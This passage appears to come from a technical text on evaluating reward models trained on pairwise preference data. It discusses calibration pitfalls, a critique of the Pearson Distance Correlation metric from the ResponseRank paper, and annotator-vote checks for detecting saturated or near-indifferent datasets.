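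Vote shares are noisy even when each pair is answered several times. Li and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 pairs with ten answers each. A share of ten votes has a standard error of up to 0.16, so a model that predicted the true probabilities exactly would still have a mean squared error of up to 0.025.

Two mistakes can make calibration results meaningless. The first is to measure calibration using the model's probability for the chosen response, which preference files often list first. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) warns against this because the "correct" outcome is then always 1. Shuffling the order within each pair fixes the problem. The second mistake is to treat a low calibration error as proof of learning. In the same paper, calibration error fell as label noise increased because predictions collapsed toward 50%, and a model that always predicts 50% is perfectly calibrated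 on shuffled pairs.

Like the choices themselves, calibration is a weak test of large gaps, because large gaps of different sizes predict nearly the same choice rates. Telling a gap of 4 from a gap of 6 takes about 300 answers.

### Pearson Distance Correlation

*ResponseRank* introduces the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC), which measures spacing alone. It is the correlation between the absolute sizes of the true and predicted gaps across random pairs of options. A value of 1 means that predicted sizes increase linearly with true sizes, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship.

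Suppose the true gaps are 1, 2 and 6. Predictions of 2, 4 and 12 get a PDC of 1, although they would fail a calibration test. Predictions of −1, 2 and −6 also get 1, although two of the signs are wrong. So PDC can supplement accuracy but can't replace it. It also can't detect when a reward model's scale is wrong, which matters when a developer sets how hard training should push toward high scores.

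In the simulated experiments with all the data, the Bradley–Terry baseline had a PDC of 0.50 to 0.53, *ResponseRank* 0.56 to 0.68, and the version with shuffled times 0.23 to 0.27. The researchers conclude that a model learns something about distances from ordinary choices and more from strength signals.

The first conclusion is uncertain because a model can get a high PDC from the order alone. Options that are far apart in rank tend to be far apart in utility. If the true utilities follow a normal distribution and a model ranks the options perfectly but spaces them evenly, its PDC is 0.94. The paper argues that the baseline of zero holds even for a model with perfect order, but its demonstration shuffles the sizes of individual gaps, and gaps that come from one set of scores can't vary independently. A fairer baseline is the PDC of evenly spaced scores in the model's own order.

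The main obstacle to using PDC is that it requires the true utilities, which nobody has for real preferences. As a proxy, the researchers propose training a Bradley–Terry model on the whole dataset and treating its scores as the true utilities when judging models trained on smaller parts of it. This works where the full dataset determines the utility gaps well, but for near-unanimous pairs the proxy's gaps depend on regularization and training time, so a model could do well by sharing the proxy's errors.

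### Signs of an uninformative dataset

A developer can detect many of these problems before training by collecting four answers to each of a few hundred pairs. The next table lists what to look for in those answers and in a first fitted model.

| Check | Mostly saturated | Mostly near-indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of four annotators | Nearly all 4–0 | About 12% 4–0, 50% 3–1 and 38% 2–2 |
| Agreement between two annotators | Close to 100% | Close to 50% |
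| Graded answers | Mostly the top level | Mostly ties and "slightly better" |
| Held-out accuracy | Close to 100% after little data | Just above 50%, however much data |
| Held-out logistic loss | Close to 0 | Close to 0.69 |
| Fitted gaps | Keep growing during training and depend on regularization | Close to zero, unless the model memorizes its training answers |

Low accuracy alone doesn't show that the pairs are close, because the model may lack the right features. If annotators mostly agree but the model can't predict their choices, the problem is in the model. Evenly split votes can also come from groups of annotators with opposing preferences.

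Average agreement can also hide a bad mixture of pairs. If half the pairs are certain and half are even, two annotators will agree 75% of the time, the same rate as in a dataset where every pair has a gap of 1.8. The uniform dataset is good for measuring distances, but the mixed one provides almost no information about them. With four annotators, 19% of pairs split 2–2 in the mixed dataset, compared with 9% in the uniform one. Four answers to each of 200 pairs are usually enough to see this difference.
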